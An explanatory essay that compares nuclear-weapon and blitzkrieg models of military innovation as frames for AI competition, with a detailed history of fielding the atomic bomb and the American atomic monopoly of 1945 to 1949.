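# Nuclear weapons versus blitzkrieg as models of how new technology becomes military power

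## What are the two models, and how can they be compared?

The nuclear model and the blitzkrieg model are two accounts of how new technology becomes military power. In the nuclear model, power goes to whoever invents the technology, while in the blitzkrieg model it goes to whoever works out how to fight with it. Both models are named after examples from the Second World War. In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, which it had first tested three weeks earlier. In May and June 1940 Germany beat France with tanks, aircraft and radios, all of which France had too. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) and war draw on both cases, and reach very different conclusions about who stands to gain.

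In the nuclear model, inventing the technology is hard, but using it requires little change in the armed forces. Building the weapon takes years of science and a great deal of money, and most countries can't do it. Once it works, existing bomber crews can learn to drop it, and generals can run the rest of the force much as before. The first country to build the weapon should therefore gain military power within weeks or months, and keep its lead until a rival builds its own. How long that takes depends on the rival's scientists, budget and spies, and hardly at all on how good its army is.

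In the blitzkrieg model, rivals have much the same technology, and the one that organizes best to use it is predicted to win. *Blitzkrieg*, German for "lightning war", is the popular name for the way Germany fought early in the Second World War. Its core was combined arms, which means using tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. An armed force has to build this ability rather than buy it, by writing a new doctrine (the methods it teaches and expects its units to fight by), retraining its people, and promoting officers who believe in the new methods over those who built their careers on the old ones. This takes years, so the model predicts slow gains. The winner need not have invented the technology. Its lead lasts until rivals reorganize too, which may happen soon after one bad defeat or never.

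Many militaries have gained little from technologies they invented. Larsen (2018) recounts in *Power and Arms* that between 1850 and 1880 the French Navy was first with shell guns, a steam warship, an ironclad, a steel hull and a mechanically powered submarine. But it didn't overtake the British, because internal disagreements kept it from building these inventions into a strategy. The British later made a similar mistake with the aircraft carrier. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) how the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first wanted its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the Americans and Japanese used carriers as mobile airfields. He also notes that all of Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth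 century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to deploy armies quickly.

Such stories support the blitzkrieg model, though perhaps less than they seem to. Scholars of military innovation tend to look for puzzles, and an inventor who loses is more puzzling than one who wins.

### Why the choice matters for AI

The two models imply different kinds of competition over AI. On the nuclear model, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) may produce something that gives its country a decisive edge almost as soon as it works. The outcome then depends on which developer succeeds first and on the chip makers and data center owners that supply its computing power. A government that believes this should guard the developers' secrets and keep the best chips away from its rivals, but it doesn't need to worry much about whether its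 military officers understand AI.

In the blitzkrieg model, military advantage depends mainly on how armed forces adapt to a new technology. A six-month lead at a frontier AI developer matters little if the navy then needs six years to change how it fights. A defense ministry that believes this should focus most on exercises, training, purchasing rules and promotions, and should watch how rival armed forces use AI more closely than what rival companies announce.

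At first sight, two features of AI make it seem to fit the blitzkrieg model. First, AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has uses across the whole economy and brings benefits through many later inventions and changes. Second, some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. A country that can download a good model doesn't have to invent one, whereas nuclear weapons were never openly released in this way.

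A counterargument is that AI might enable a wonder weapon, a capability that would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes one that could override cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. The essay also presents political scientist Jeffrey Ding's opposing argument that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb such technologies often mattered more than its ability to invent them.

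### Adoption-capacity theory

Most inventions fall somewhere between the two models. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), treats the contrast as a matter of degree. He argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires, and that a state needs enough financial and organizational capacity to adopt it.

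He calls the money side financial intensity. It depends first on the cost of each unit of hardware, partly because cheap hardware lets a force experiment. Larsen notes that the rifle existed for two hundred years before factories made it cheap enough to appear regularly on battlefields, whereas a B-2 bomber costs between one and two billion dollars, too much for any air force to try out many of them. Financial intensity also depends on whether civilian industry shares the cost. Unlike stealth technology, railways were useful to merchants, so dense networks spread around the world and no country could easily keep an advantage in them.

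The other half of the theory, organizational capital, is harder to measure. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz describes it as the nontechnological side of how armed forces generate power, including doctrine, education and training. He suggests several indirect measures. One is how narrowly a force defines its task, since a force that confuses its goal with its favorite method will resist other methods. His example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower led it to measure success by body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn. Another is how much the force spends on experimentation. A third is age, based on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that organizations become more rigid as they get older. According to Nikolaj Hoejer's review of the book for the Yale Review of International Studies (*Book Review*, 2018),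 Horowitz counts the age of national armed forces from the last change of regime or the last major war the country lost. By that count, the German army of 1940 was younger than the French army, because Germany had lost the First World War and France had won it.

The basic prediction is that the more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer states try to adopt it. The mix of the two also matters, because they favor different countries. High costs favor rich countries, but the need to reorganize often hurts them, since the forces that did best under the old methods have the most to unlearn. It also gives any country that manages the change a longer lead.

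| Money needed | Organizational change needed | What the theory implies | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very slow spread and a long lead; most states look for allies or countermeasures | Aircraft carriers |
| High | Low | Rich states pull away from the rest; the lead ends when another state can pay | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Poor but flexible groups gain; older, successful ones stumble | Suicide bombing |
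| Low | Low | Fast spread, little lasting advantage for anyone | None |

(The book's remaining case, the battleship, comes out in the middle on both.)

Horowitz rates nuclear weapons as very expensive but organizationally easy to adopt. Even a crude bomb is so destructive that a state can gain military power from it without much skill. Albert Chavez's review of Horowitz's book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes the further point that a state can pay for a nuclear program gradually and still end up with something that matters, which is not true of a battleship or a carrier. On this account, expense did much to keep the number of nuclear states small, as did American alliances, because many countries that could have built a bomb chose to rely on the United States instead. The price has fallen as knowledge has spread.

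Carriers are both very expensive and very hard to learn to operate, because aircraft must be launched and recovered in concert with the rest of a fleet. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that the Chinese navy had worked at it for two decades and was only starting to become competent, and that the Soviet Union had tried for decades and failed. Most countries have preferred to threaten other countries' carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

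The rating for nuclear weapons largely restates the nuclear model. The blitzkrieg model, which doesn't match any single row of the table, describes what happens once money and access no longer separate rivals and organization becomes the main difference between them. If that is right, the United States, as the richest military power and the one most invested in its current way of fighting, should hope that AI follows the nuclear model.

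Critics complain that the theory can be circular. Hoejer argues that because nobody can observe organizational capital directly, it is tempting to infer that a state had the capacity from the fact that it adopted the innovation. Horowitz recognized this danger and insisted on measuring capacity before the innovation appears, but that has proved difficult. When he tested the theory on terrorist groups, he found that younger groups were more likely to take up suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted every group's age up to 2006, even if the group had lasted only a year. They add that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, quite possibly because they already wanted to use it. He also treated every group that didn't adopt the tactic as unable to do so. When Gilli and Gilli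 added a rough measure of each group's incentive to adopt, the theory's key variable was not statistically significant in seven of their nine analyses.

This criticism weakens the measure more than the idea. Gilli and Gilli accept that organization affects how innovations spread in general, and their *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt advanced drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, Kreuzer reviewed the predictions about drones in his own 2014 study and judged that the main ones had largely held up. Still, circular reasoning is a real risk for anyone reading history. Saying that France lost in 1940 because its army lacked organizational capital explains nothing if the defeat is the only evidence that it lacked it.

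### Four measures

Dates are harder to bend. For any military technology one can ask how long it took, counting from the first working version, to reach each of these points:

- First effective use, when the technology makes a real difference to a battle or a campaign and doesn't merely turn up at one.
- A dependable force, with enough trained and supplied units that a commander can count on them. Getting there is mostly a matter of fielding, which means putting a working invention into the hands of units able to use it in war.
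- A settled doctrine, when the force has stopped arguing about the basics of what the technology is for and teaches one set of methods.
- A match by a rival, when another country can do much the same. A rival's first successful test and its first comparable force may come years apart, and then both dates matter.

Adoption-capacity theory combines some of these. It measures adoption from what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when the world first learns roughly what the innovation can do. For the atomic bomb, that was Hiroshima. From then on, the theory classifies each state as either having adopted the innovation or not. Hoejer also objects to this classification, because it counts France as a failure even though it has smaller carriers, and it puts the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army in the same category because both have rifles.

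If a technology follows the nuclear model, effective use, a dependable force and a settled doctrine should all come quickly, and how long the lead lasts should depend on the rival's science and money. If it follows the blitzkrieg model, effective use should come late, at about the same time as the doctrine, and rivals who own the same machines should still need years to catch up. A technology could also fall between the two models. For example, a weapon might be usable within weeks but still need a decade before anyone could rely on it or agree on what it was for.

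The measures have weaknesses. Doctrine seldom settles on a particular day, and first effective use requires a war. The atomic bomb arrived in the middle of one. The carrier dates from 1918, but the first carrier strikes to cripple a battle fleet were the British attack on Taranto in November 1940 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor a year later. Some of that delay came from the Royal Navy's preference for battleships, but much of it was peacetime. A long wait for first use is therefore weak evidence for the blitzkrieg model on its own, and the times to a dependable force and a settled doctrine deserve more weight. AI, as a general-purpose technology, also has no single date on which it starts to work, so each military use of it must be timed separately.

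## How was the atomic bomb used in war three weeks after its first test?

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, and dropped one on Hiroshima on August 6. The nuclear model predicts a gap this short, and it is mostly right about the bomb. But Americans had spent almost two years before the test working on how to deliver the bomb, and they used an airplane that had cost more to develop than the bomb had.

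### Making the material

The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. That was less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. But the project's workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 in June 1944, and because turnover was high, far more people worked on it in total. Historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

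Few of them designed bombs. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent of the money. About 84 percent went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the fissile material. When neutrons hit the atoms of this material, the atoms split and release energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction.

Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, reports that by March 1940 physicists knew a bomb would need uranium-235, which makes up only 1 part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain the reaction. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary refining can't separate them. The project had to sort their atoms on an industrial scale by a weight difference of only about 1 percent. It built plants at Oak Ridge for three different methods, and the two largest cost about $500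 million each. At Hanford, it made plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb, by bombarding uranium with neutrons in reactors.

All this produced enough material for just two bombs by August 1, 1945, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history of the service that dropped them. The core of a third was due to leave New Mexico around August 12. Soon after the surrender, the bombing unit's headquarters reported that its commander had learned in early June that one bomb would be available on August 6, and that "the limiting factor was production." The airmen were ready by the end of July, so they did not delay the attack.

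### Getting the bomb to Japan

Preparations to use the bomb began while it was still a set of calculations. In August 1943 a navy plane started dropping scale models over a test range in Virginia. The first models, which the designers had made by cutting an ordinary bomb in half and joining the ends with sewer pipe, fell in a flat spin. Cully's *Operation SILVERPLATE* describes how the physicist Norman Ramsey meanwhile looked for an airplane that could carry two very different weapons, a thin one 17 feet long and a round one up to six feet across. He found only two candidates, the American B-29 and the British Lancaster, and recommended seriously considering the Lancaster. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces (the forerunner of the US Air Force), insisted on a B-29 with an American crew.

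Silverplate was the code name for the B-29s that the Air Forces modified to carry the bomb. Airmen and scientists agreed on the changes at a meeting in Ohio on November 29, 1943. Mechanics then spent more than 6,000 hours on the first plane, joining its two bomb bays into one and fitting new doors and racks. When tests began in California in March 1944, the first three bombs stuck in the release mechanism. Another fell too early, onto the bay doors, and the round bomb wobbled badly as it fell. Engineers copied a British release and redesigned the round bomb's tail.

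Then the designers had to abandon the long bomb. It was meant to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but impurities in Hanford's plutonium would have started the reaction too soon. They switched the weapon to uranium, which allowed a much shorter barrel. The new version fitted an ordinary B-29 bomb bay, which made much of the work on the first plane unnecessary.

The Air Forces ordered 54 Silverplate aircraft and received 46 before the war ended. Brookings puts the cost of the modifications, the training and the unit's logistics at $76 million. That is about 4 percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project if the figure is in wartime dollars, and well under 1 percent if it is in 1996 dollars, like most of Brookings' totals.

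For crews, the Air Forces took a squadron that was well into ordinary B-29 training and moved it in September 1944 to Wendover, an isolated base in Utah. On December 17 it became the core of the 509th Composite Group, which was authorized 225 officers and 1,542 men and was meant to have fifteen bombers. The group also had its own transport planes, mechanics and military police, so that few outsiders needed to know about it. Its commander, Colonel Paul Tibbets, was an experienced combat pilot who had been testing B-29s, and he was the only member of the group who knew its real mission. In January 1945 crews took ten of the group's planes to Cuba to practice long flights over water and bombing from very high altitude. They didn't practice formation flying, because they would attack almost alone.

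Much of the other work fell to a separate unit at Wendover. Dvorak (2012), in *The Other Atomic Bomb Commander*, recounts that it assembled 71 test bombs between May and July 1945 and made 54 test drops in June and July. The unit was short of crews for months. In May its test section wrote in its diary that the 509th's own test bombing was unsatisfactory and its data unreliable. The 509th's transport squadron also began with too few crews and no regular schedule. Dvorak is the son-in-law of the officer who ran the base and wants him to get more credit, but he draws on records from the time. They show ordinary military disorganization that took about half a year to fix.

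The group's overseas base was Tinian, a Pacific island that American forces had captured in the summer of 1944. They then made it the largest air base in the world, according to the National Museum of the Pacific War's *Coral Runway Fragment*. The 509th's bomber crews began arriving on June 11, 1945. *We all aged ten years until the plane cleared the island* (2012) reports that Los Alamos and the other Manhattan Project sites sent about 50 people to prepare the bombs, at least a third of them civilian scientists. They rehearsed by assembling dummy bombs, and the crews dropped five dummies of the uranium bomb before Hiroshima and four of the plutonium bomb before Nagasaki.

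In late July the crews also flew 38 sorties over Japan with 10,000-pound conventional bombs, painted orange and nicknamed pumpkins. These flights let the crews practice near their targets and got the Japanese used to seeing a few B-29s flying very high. The uranium and other parts arrived by warship and transport plane at the end of the month, and then everyone waited for clear weather.

Seven B-29s took part in the attack of August 6. Three checked the weather over possible targets, one waited at Iwo Jima as a spare, and three flew to Hiroshima, one with the bomb and two with cameras and instruments. William Parsons, a navy officer from Los Alamos, finished assembling the bomb in flight. The crews met no fighters and only about twenty inaccurate bursts of antiaircraft fire.

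The attack of August 9 used six planes and came close to failing. One observation plane missed the meeting point. Cloud hid Kokura, the main target, through three bombing runs, and 600 gallons of the bomber's fuel were stuck in a tank. The crew went on to Nagasaki with enough fuel for one run and flew most of that run by radar, despite orders to aim by sight. The bombardier found a gap in the clouds at the last moment. The plane landed on Okinawa with a few gallons left. If it had come down in the sea with the bomb aboard, the United States would have lost half the bombs it had at the start of the month.

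### Was fielding nearly trivial?

Preparing to drop the bomb was fairly simple compared with making the uranium and plutonium. The 509th was smaller than an ordinary B-29 wing, which had 112 bombers and about 11,000 people, according to EBSCO. Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot and military historian, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) that neither modifying the planes nor assembling the bombs was as complex as the people guarding the program pretended.

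The Air Forces also did not need a new doctrine. They were already burning down Japanese cities, so thoroughly that Arnold had to put several off limits to keep them intact for the atomic bomb. Crews had to learn a few new flying skills, above all a sharp 150-degree turn after the drop to escape the blast, but these took only months to teach. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* grants that scientists did not consider the atomic bomb "just another bomb" but concludes that airmen delivered it much as they had delivered hundreds of thousands of others.

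The Air Forces also avoided reorganizing by bypassing most of their own organization. The president, the secretary of war, Arnold, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made the decisions about the 509th. Even after the surrender, the headquarters in charge of strategic bombing in the Pacific reported that it knew little about who had authorized the program. This arrangement can work for one group of 1,800 people, but it is hard to see how an army could adopt tanks that way.

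However, the 509th could stay small because it borrowed so much from the rest of the war effort, starting with the B-29. *Hitting Home* (Haulman, 1999) repeats the usual description of the B-29 program as a "three-billion-dollar gamble." Other sources roughly support that figure. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official tables, lists 3,763 B-29s delivered by August 1945. *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?*, from the private website Nuclear Companion, prices one wartime version at $618,045. At that price, the planes alone cost about $2.3 billion, not counting development or the modifications that many needed after leaving the factory. The same site gives a higher estimate of $3.7 billion for 3,943 planes. So the B-29 program probably cost one and a half to two times as much as the Manhattan Project.

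Charging all of that to the atomic bomb would be unfair, because the B-29 was designed for ordinary bombing and only about 1 in 80 became a Silverplate plane. But the bomb would have been much harder to use against Japan without the B-29, because the Lancaster had a shorter range and would have needed closer bases.

The bomb seemed easy to field in August 1945 partly because other people had already done the hard work of fielding the B-29. The Air Forces ordered 1,664 of the planes before the prototype had flown, and the engines kept overheating and catching fire. In March and April 1944, mechanics worked for 44 days through wind and snow at four Kansas bases to get the first planes fit for combat. On the first raid against Japan that June, flown from China, 68 planes took off and only 47 bombed the target area. Japanese aircraft shot down one, and four crashed. Supplying each combat flight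 from China took about six cargo flights over the Himalayas. Arnold soon replaced the commander, but even Curtis LeMay, who later ran the American nuclear bomber force, at first managed only about one sortie per plane per month against Japan.

The islands mattered just as much. From China, the B-29s could reach only the southwestern end of Japan. The Marianas, the island group that includes Tinian, put Tokyo within range and were far easier to supply. The spare plane was on Iwo Jima, and the United States had held Okinawa, where the Nagasaki crew landed, for less than two months.

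### Twenty-one days

The atomic bomb went from its first working version to its first effective use in 21 days. The aircraft carrier took 22 years, though many of those were peacetime. The bomb's count could even be zero, because the device tested in July was of the plutonium type used at Nagasaki, and nobody had exploded a uranium bomb before Hiroshima. One airplane destroyed most of that city, which counts as effective use by any definition. Historians still argue over how far the two attacks caused Japan's surrender, since the Soviet Union also declared war that week.

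The three-week figure excludes the preparation. Converting the first plane and preparing the force took about 20 months, and the last ten were spent training the crews and moving them overseas. If the Air Forces had waited for a successful test before starting, the first attack would probably have come in 1946 at the earliest. They could start early because the physicists, despite getting one of the bomb shapes wrong, could tell them roughly how large and heavy the bomb would be.

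Several other conditions made the bomb easy to field. A few units were enough, so Arnold could handpick people for the 509th without changing anyone else's job. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief military adviser, had predicted that the bomb would fail, but a single explosion proved him wrong and made its effect obvious without years of exercises. The military also already had a delivery system, along with bases and people who knew how to run it.

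Finally, Japan had no counter to the bombers, because by August 1945 it no longer had a strong fighter defense. The Silverplate planes carried guns only in the tail, which saved weight but would have been rash against such a defense. Sending a single bomber with one of only two bombs would also have been much riskier.

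## What did the United States gain from its atomic monopoly, 1945–1949?

For just over four years after the New Mexico test, only the United States had atomic bombs. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blocked the land routes from western Germany to Berlin, even though the American monopoly should have been a great advantage if the nuclear model is right. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have gone further if the bomb hadn't existed. But for most of the period the United States had very few bombs and no quick way to use them.

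### Counting the bombs

In September 1945 Major General Lauris Norstad, a planner for the Army Air Forces, worked out how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple the Soviet Union at the start of a war. His smaller plan used 39 bombs on 15 cities, ten on enemy bases and ten on waterways such as the Suez Canal. He expected only 48 percent to succeed, since some bombers would never arrive, others would miss and some bombs would be duds, so he raised the total from 59 to 123. A larger plan for 66 cities needed 466. General Groves, who had material for one or two bombs at the time, called these numbers excessive because one bomb was enough to ruin a city.

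The United States passed Norstad's minimum in 1949 and his higher figure in 1952, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, gives higher warhead counts in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total power, in millions of tons of TNT (Department of Energy) | Bombs (NRDC) |
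|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The two series probably describe the same stockpile, because every NRDC figure here is the midpoint, rounded up, between the official figures for that year and the next. NRDC seems to have treated the official numbers as midyear counts and estimated December totals from them. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives 56 bombs for 1948, which is the official total before subtracting the six that the government retired that year.

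These numbers describe a stockpile of parts, not bombs ready to drop, and a count of cores could be higher than a count of complete sets. Abrahamson, who wrote a history of the Army's first assembly teams, explains why nobody kept a plutonium bomb in one piece. Its batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days. Heat from the plutonium core would soften the explosives around it within hours. The initiator, a small part that releases neutrons to start the chain reaction, relied on polonium, half of which decays in about four months.

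### The warning of April 1947

In January 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the Manhattan Project's plants and bombs. On April 3 its chairman, David Lilienthal, gave President Truman a short report on their condition. According to *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), the report left the number of complete bombs blank, and Lilienthal supplied it aloud. Hewlett and Duncan couldn't print the number either, but the historian David Rosenberg later concluded that there were probably parts for seven. Truman was visibly shocked by the report, which also stated that none of the bombs was assembled, that the civilian assembly teams had broken up, and that the military hadn't finished training replacements.

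The wartime project had aimed to make a few bombs quickly, and its plants were poorly suited to regular production. Initiators came from temporary workshops in Ohio. A navy station in California failed for months before it cast acceptable explosives. The Hanford reactors were so worn that they might not last the two years needed to build new ones. On the day after Truman's briefing, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientific advisers visited Sandia, the New Mexico base that prepared the parts for storage, and found little more than a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings.

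Trained assembly crews were scarce too. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned in August 1946 that in an emergency, gathering and training a crew would take longer than making the parts of a bomb. Groves was already setting up an Army unit at Sandia to assemble bombs, with about sixty young engineering officers, none of whom had studied atomic energy. Their commander divided the work into nuclear, electrical and mechanical tasks, which three groups could learn separately and carry out at the same time. In November 1947 the unit flew the parts of six bombs and a portable building to Utah and finished assembling the bombs there. The 509th, the group that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, then flew practice missions with them and dropped one without its core.

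*The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behavior during the monopoly, reports that preparing a single bomb in 1948 still took a crew of 39 nearly two days. By the middle of that year the teams together could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers able to carry the bombs, all in the 509th. Rosenberg counted 23 in working order at the end of 1946. The bombers couldn't reach the Soviet Union from the United States, and their crews were not ready for such a war.

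This weakness only partly counts against the nuclear model, because much of it came from neglect. The country had demobilized quickly, and Congress did not decide who should run the atomic program until the summer of 1946. Once the government gave production priority, the stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years, helped by new designs. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes three tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, one of which released nearly twice the energy of the New Mexico test.

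### Diplomacy with a few bombs

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb, but American officials hoped that its mere existence would make Soviet negotiators more flexible. The first test came in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin instead took a hard line because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness".

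The Americans then conditionally offered to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control atomic energy and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Under this plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own program while the Americans still had bombs. It wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the talks failed.

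The Berlin blockade was the hardest test of the atomic monopoly. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, and by June 24, 1948, Soviet forces had closed the roads, railways and waterways that linked it to the western zones. The Soviet Union wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to signal that he might defend Western Europe with atomic weapons, but Holloway points out that these planes had not been modified to carry them.

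The air force also had no atomic bombs to put on the planes. On July 21 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Truman refused. According to Lilienthal's diary, which Wellerstein quotes, Truman told the meeting that "this isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September Truman endorsed a policy paper that told the armed forces to plan for atomic war but reserved the decision to use the bomb for the president. Meanwhile American and British planes kept Berlin supplied. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, and the founding of the West German state went ahead.

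The United States also never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb, although some Americans, including air force officers, favored a preventive war. It is far from clear that an attack would have worked. In May 1949 a committee reporting to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

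### Why did it buy so little?

The shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation. Stalin learned that the Americans had only a handful from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Most American politicians knew less. Senator Brien McMahon, the newly elected chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, admitted in a January 1949 speech that he had no idea how many bombs there were, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*. But the shortage can't explain why Truman held back before April 1947, since he seems not to have known how severe it was.

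Wellerstein puts more weight on Truman's feelings. Truman stopped further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki, and in 1948 he told the Atomic Energy commissioners that he never wanted to use the bomb again. Much of the evidence comes from Lilienthal, who wanted civilians to keep control of the bombs and so had reason to record such remarks, but other people heard Truman say similar things. In September 1948, however, he told military leaders that he would use the bomb if he had to. His reluctance probably did more to rule out blackmail than to rule out using the bomb in a major war.

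The Soviet army was another reason for caution. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* puts it at about 175 divisions, which mobilization could raise to 320 in thirty days. In March 1949 the British thought the Western allies could muster about ten divisions against an attack. An American policy paper of November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the strength of an American infantry division, so division counts exaggerate the gap, but it was still very large. The bomb mostly made up for this weakness on the ground, so it gave the United States less bargaining power than it otherwise would have.

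Holloway argues that the atomic bomb made Stalin more careful about war but also less willing to compromise. If so, the United States might have failed to win concessions even with more bombs, because Stalin wanted to avoid giving way to an atomic threat.

*The Soviet Union versus the United States* makes the best case that the monopoly deterred Stalin. In 1945 and 1946 he repeatedly backed down on issues outside the area his armies controlled. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits into the Black Sea. Even his blockade of Berlin was cautious. Soviet officers tried smaller restrictions first and made no preparations for a wider war. They didn't jam the radars that guided the airlift, and they kept working with Western officials in the center that managed its air routes. In private Stalin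 took the bomb very seriously. After the first Soviet test he remarked that if the test had come a year or a year and a half later, the Americans might have tried the bomb out on his country.

The study concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed an atomic response when they made decisions about Berlin. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war. His country was in ruins, and the American economy was still almost three times as large in 1949. The bomb probably made him more cautious, but nobody can say by how much. There is better evidence for its effect on the Americans. Holloway argues that it gave them the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. That commitment may be the monopoly's most valuable result.

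### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet atomic program was small until Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, to build a bomb as fast as possible. Spies helped the committee a great deal. According to *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, the most valuable information came from Fuchs and Ted Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos. They revealed that the long plutonium bomb, which the Americans had abandoned, would only fizzle, and so saved the Soviet designers from making the same mistake. The United States had also published a book-length account of the Manhattan Project three days after Nagasaki, which showed any other country roughly what it would have to build.

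Beria still had to turn this information into factories and a bomb. He worried that the Americans had planted some of it, so he shared the full set only with Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and had separate teams check it. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, writes that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. They tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, twenty months after the target their government had set in 1946.

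The monopoly ended much earlier than the Americans expected. Groves had predicted that it would last at least twenty years, partly because he thought the United States could control the supply of uranium, though he knew little about Soviet deposits. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) came closer, giving mid-1953 in its 1948 and 1949 forecasts as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Its agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making purified calcium, which is used to turn uranium ore into metal, but the analysts who wrote the forecasts ignored this.

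An air force program for detecting foreign tests, in routine operation only since that spring, discovered the explosion. On September 3 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried paper filters that picked up radioactive dust. The system's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. This time more flights gathered samples, the British collected their own, and the navy found traces in rainwater. Chemists worked out that the dust came from a plutonium bomb that had exploded in the last days of August.

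On September 9, 1949, the CIA's director told Truman that there might have been an atomic explosion in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). Eleven days later, some CIA analysts repeated the forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in mid-1953. Truman announced the test on September 23 so that the United States would not look ignorant if Moscow announced it first. But Stalin had wanted to keep it secret because he feared the news would make the Americans build bombs faster.

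The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, led to proposals for a huge American military buildup and set off the campaign for a hydrogen bomb, which Truman approved in January 1950. In October 1949 air force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic bombs to the northwestern United States. But the Soviet Union had almost no bombs to deliver, since it didn't have enough plutonium for a second one until November 1 or for a third until December 28.

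The outbreak of the Korean War is also some evidence of how much the monopoly had restrained Stalin. On September 24, 1949, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to invade the South, but four months later Stalin changed his mind. Burr thinks that having the bomb emboldened him. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, since two or three Soviet bombs had hardly changed the balance. The production figures support Holloway's view. By Burr's account, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and began making them in quantity in 1953, when the official American count was 1,169.

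## What did it take to build a dependable nuclear force?

Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the US Navy's Special Projects Office did most of the work of turning the bomb into a force that a president could count on. The Army Air Forces set up SAC in March 1946 to run long-range bombers, and SAC then needed several years to learn to find and hit its targets. The Special Projects Office built Polaris, a missile that a submerged submarine could fire, and sent it on its first patrol in November 1960, fifteen years after Hiroshima.

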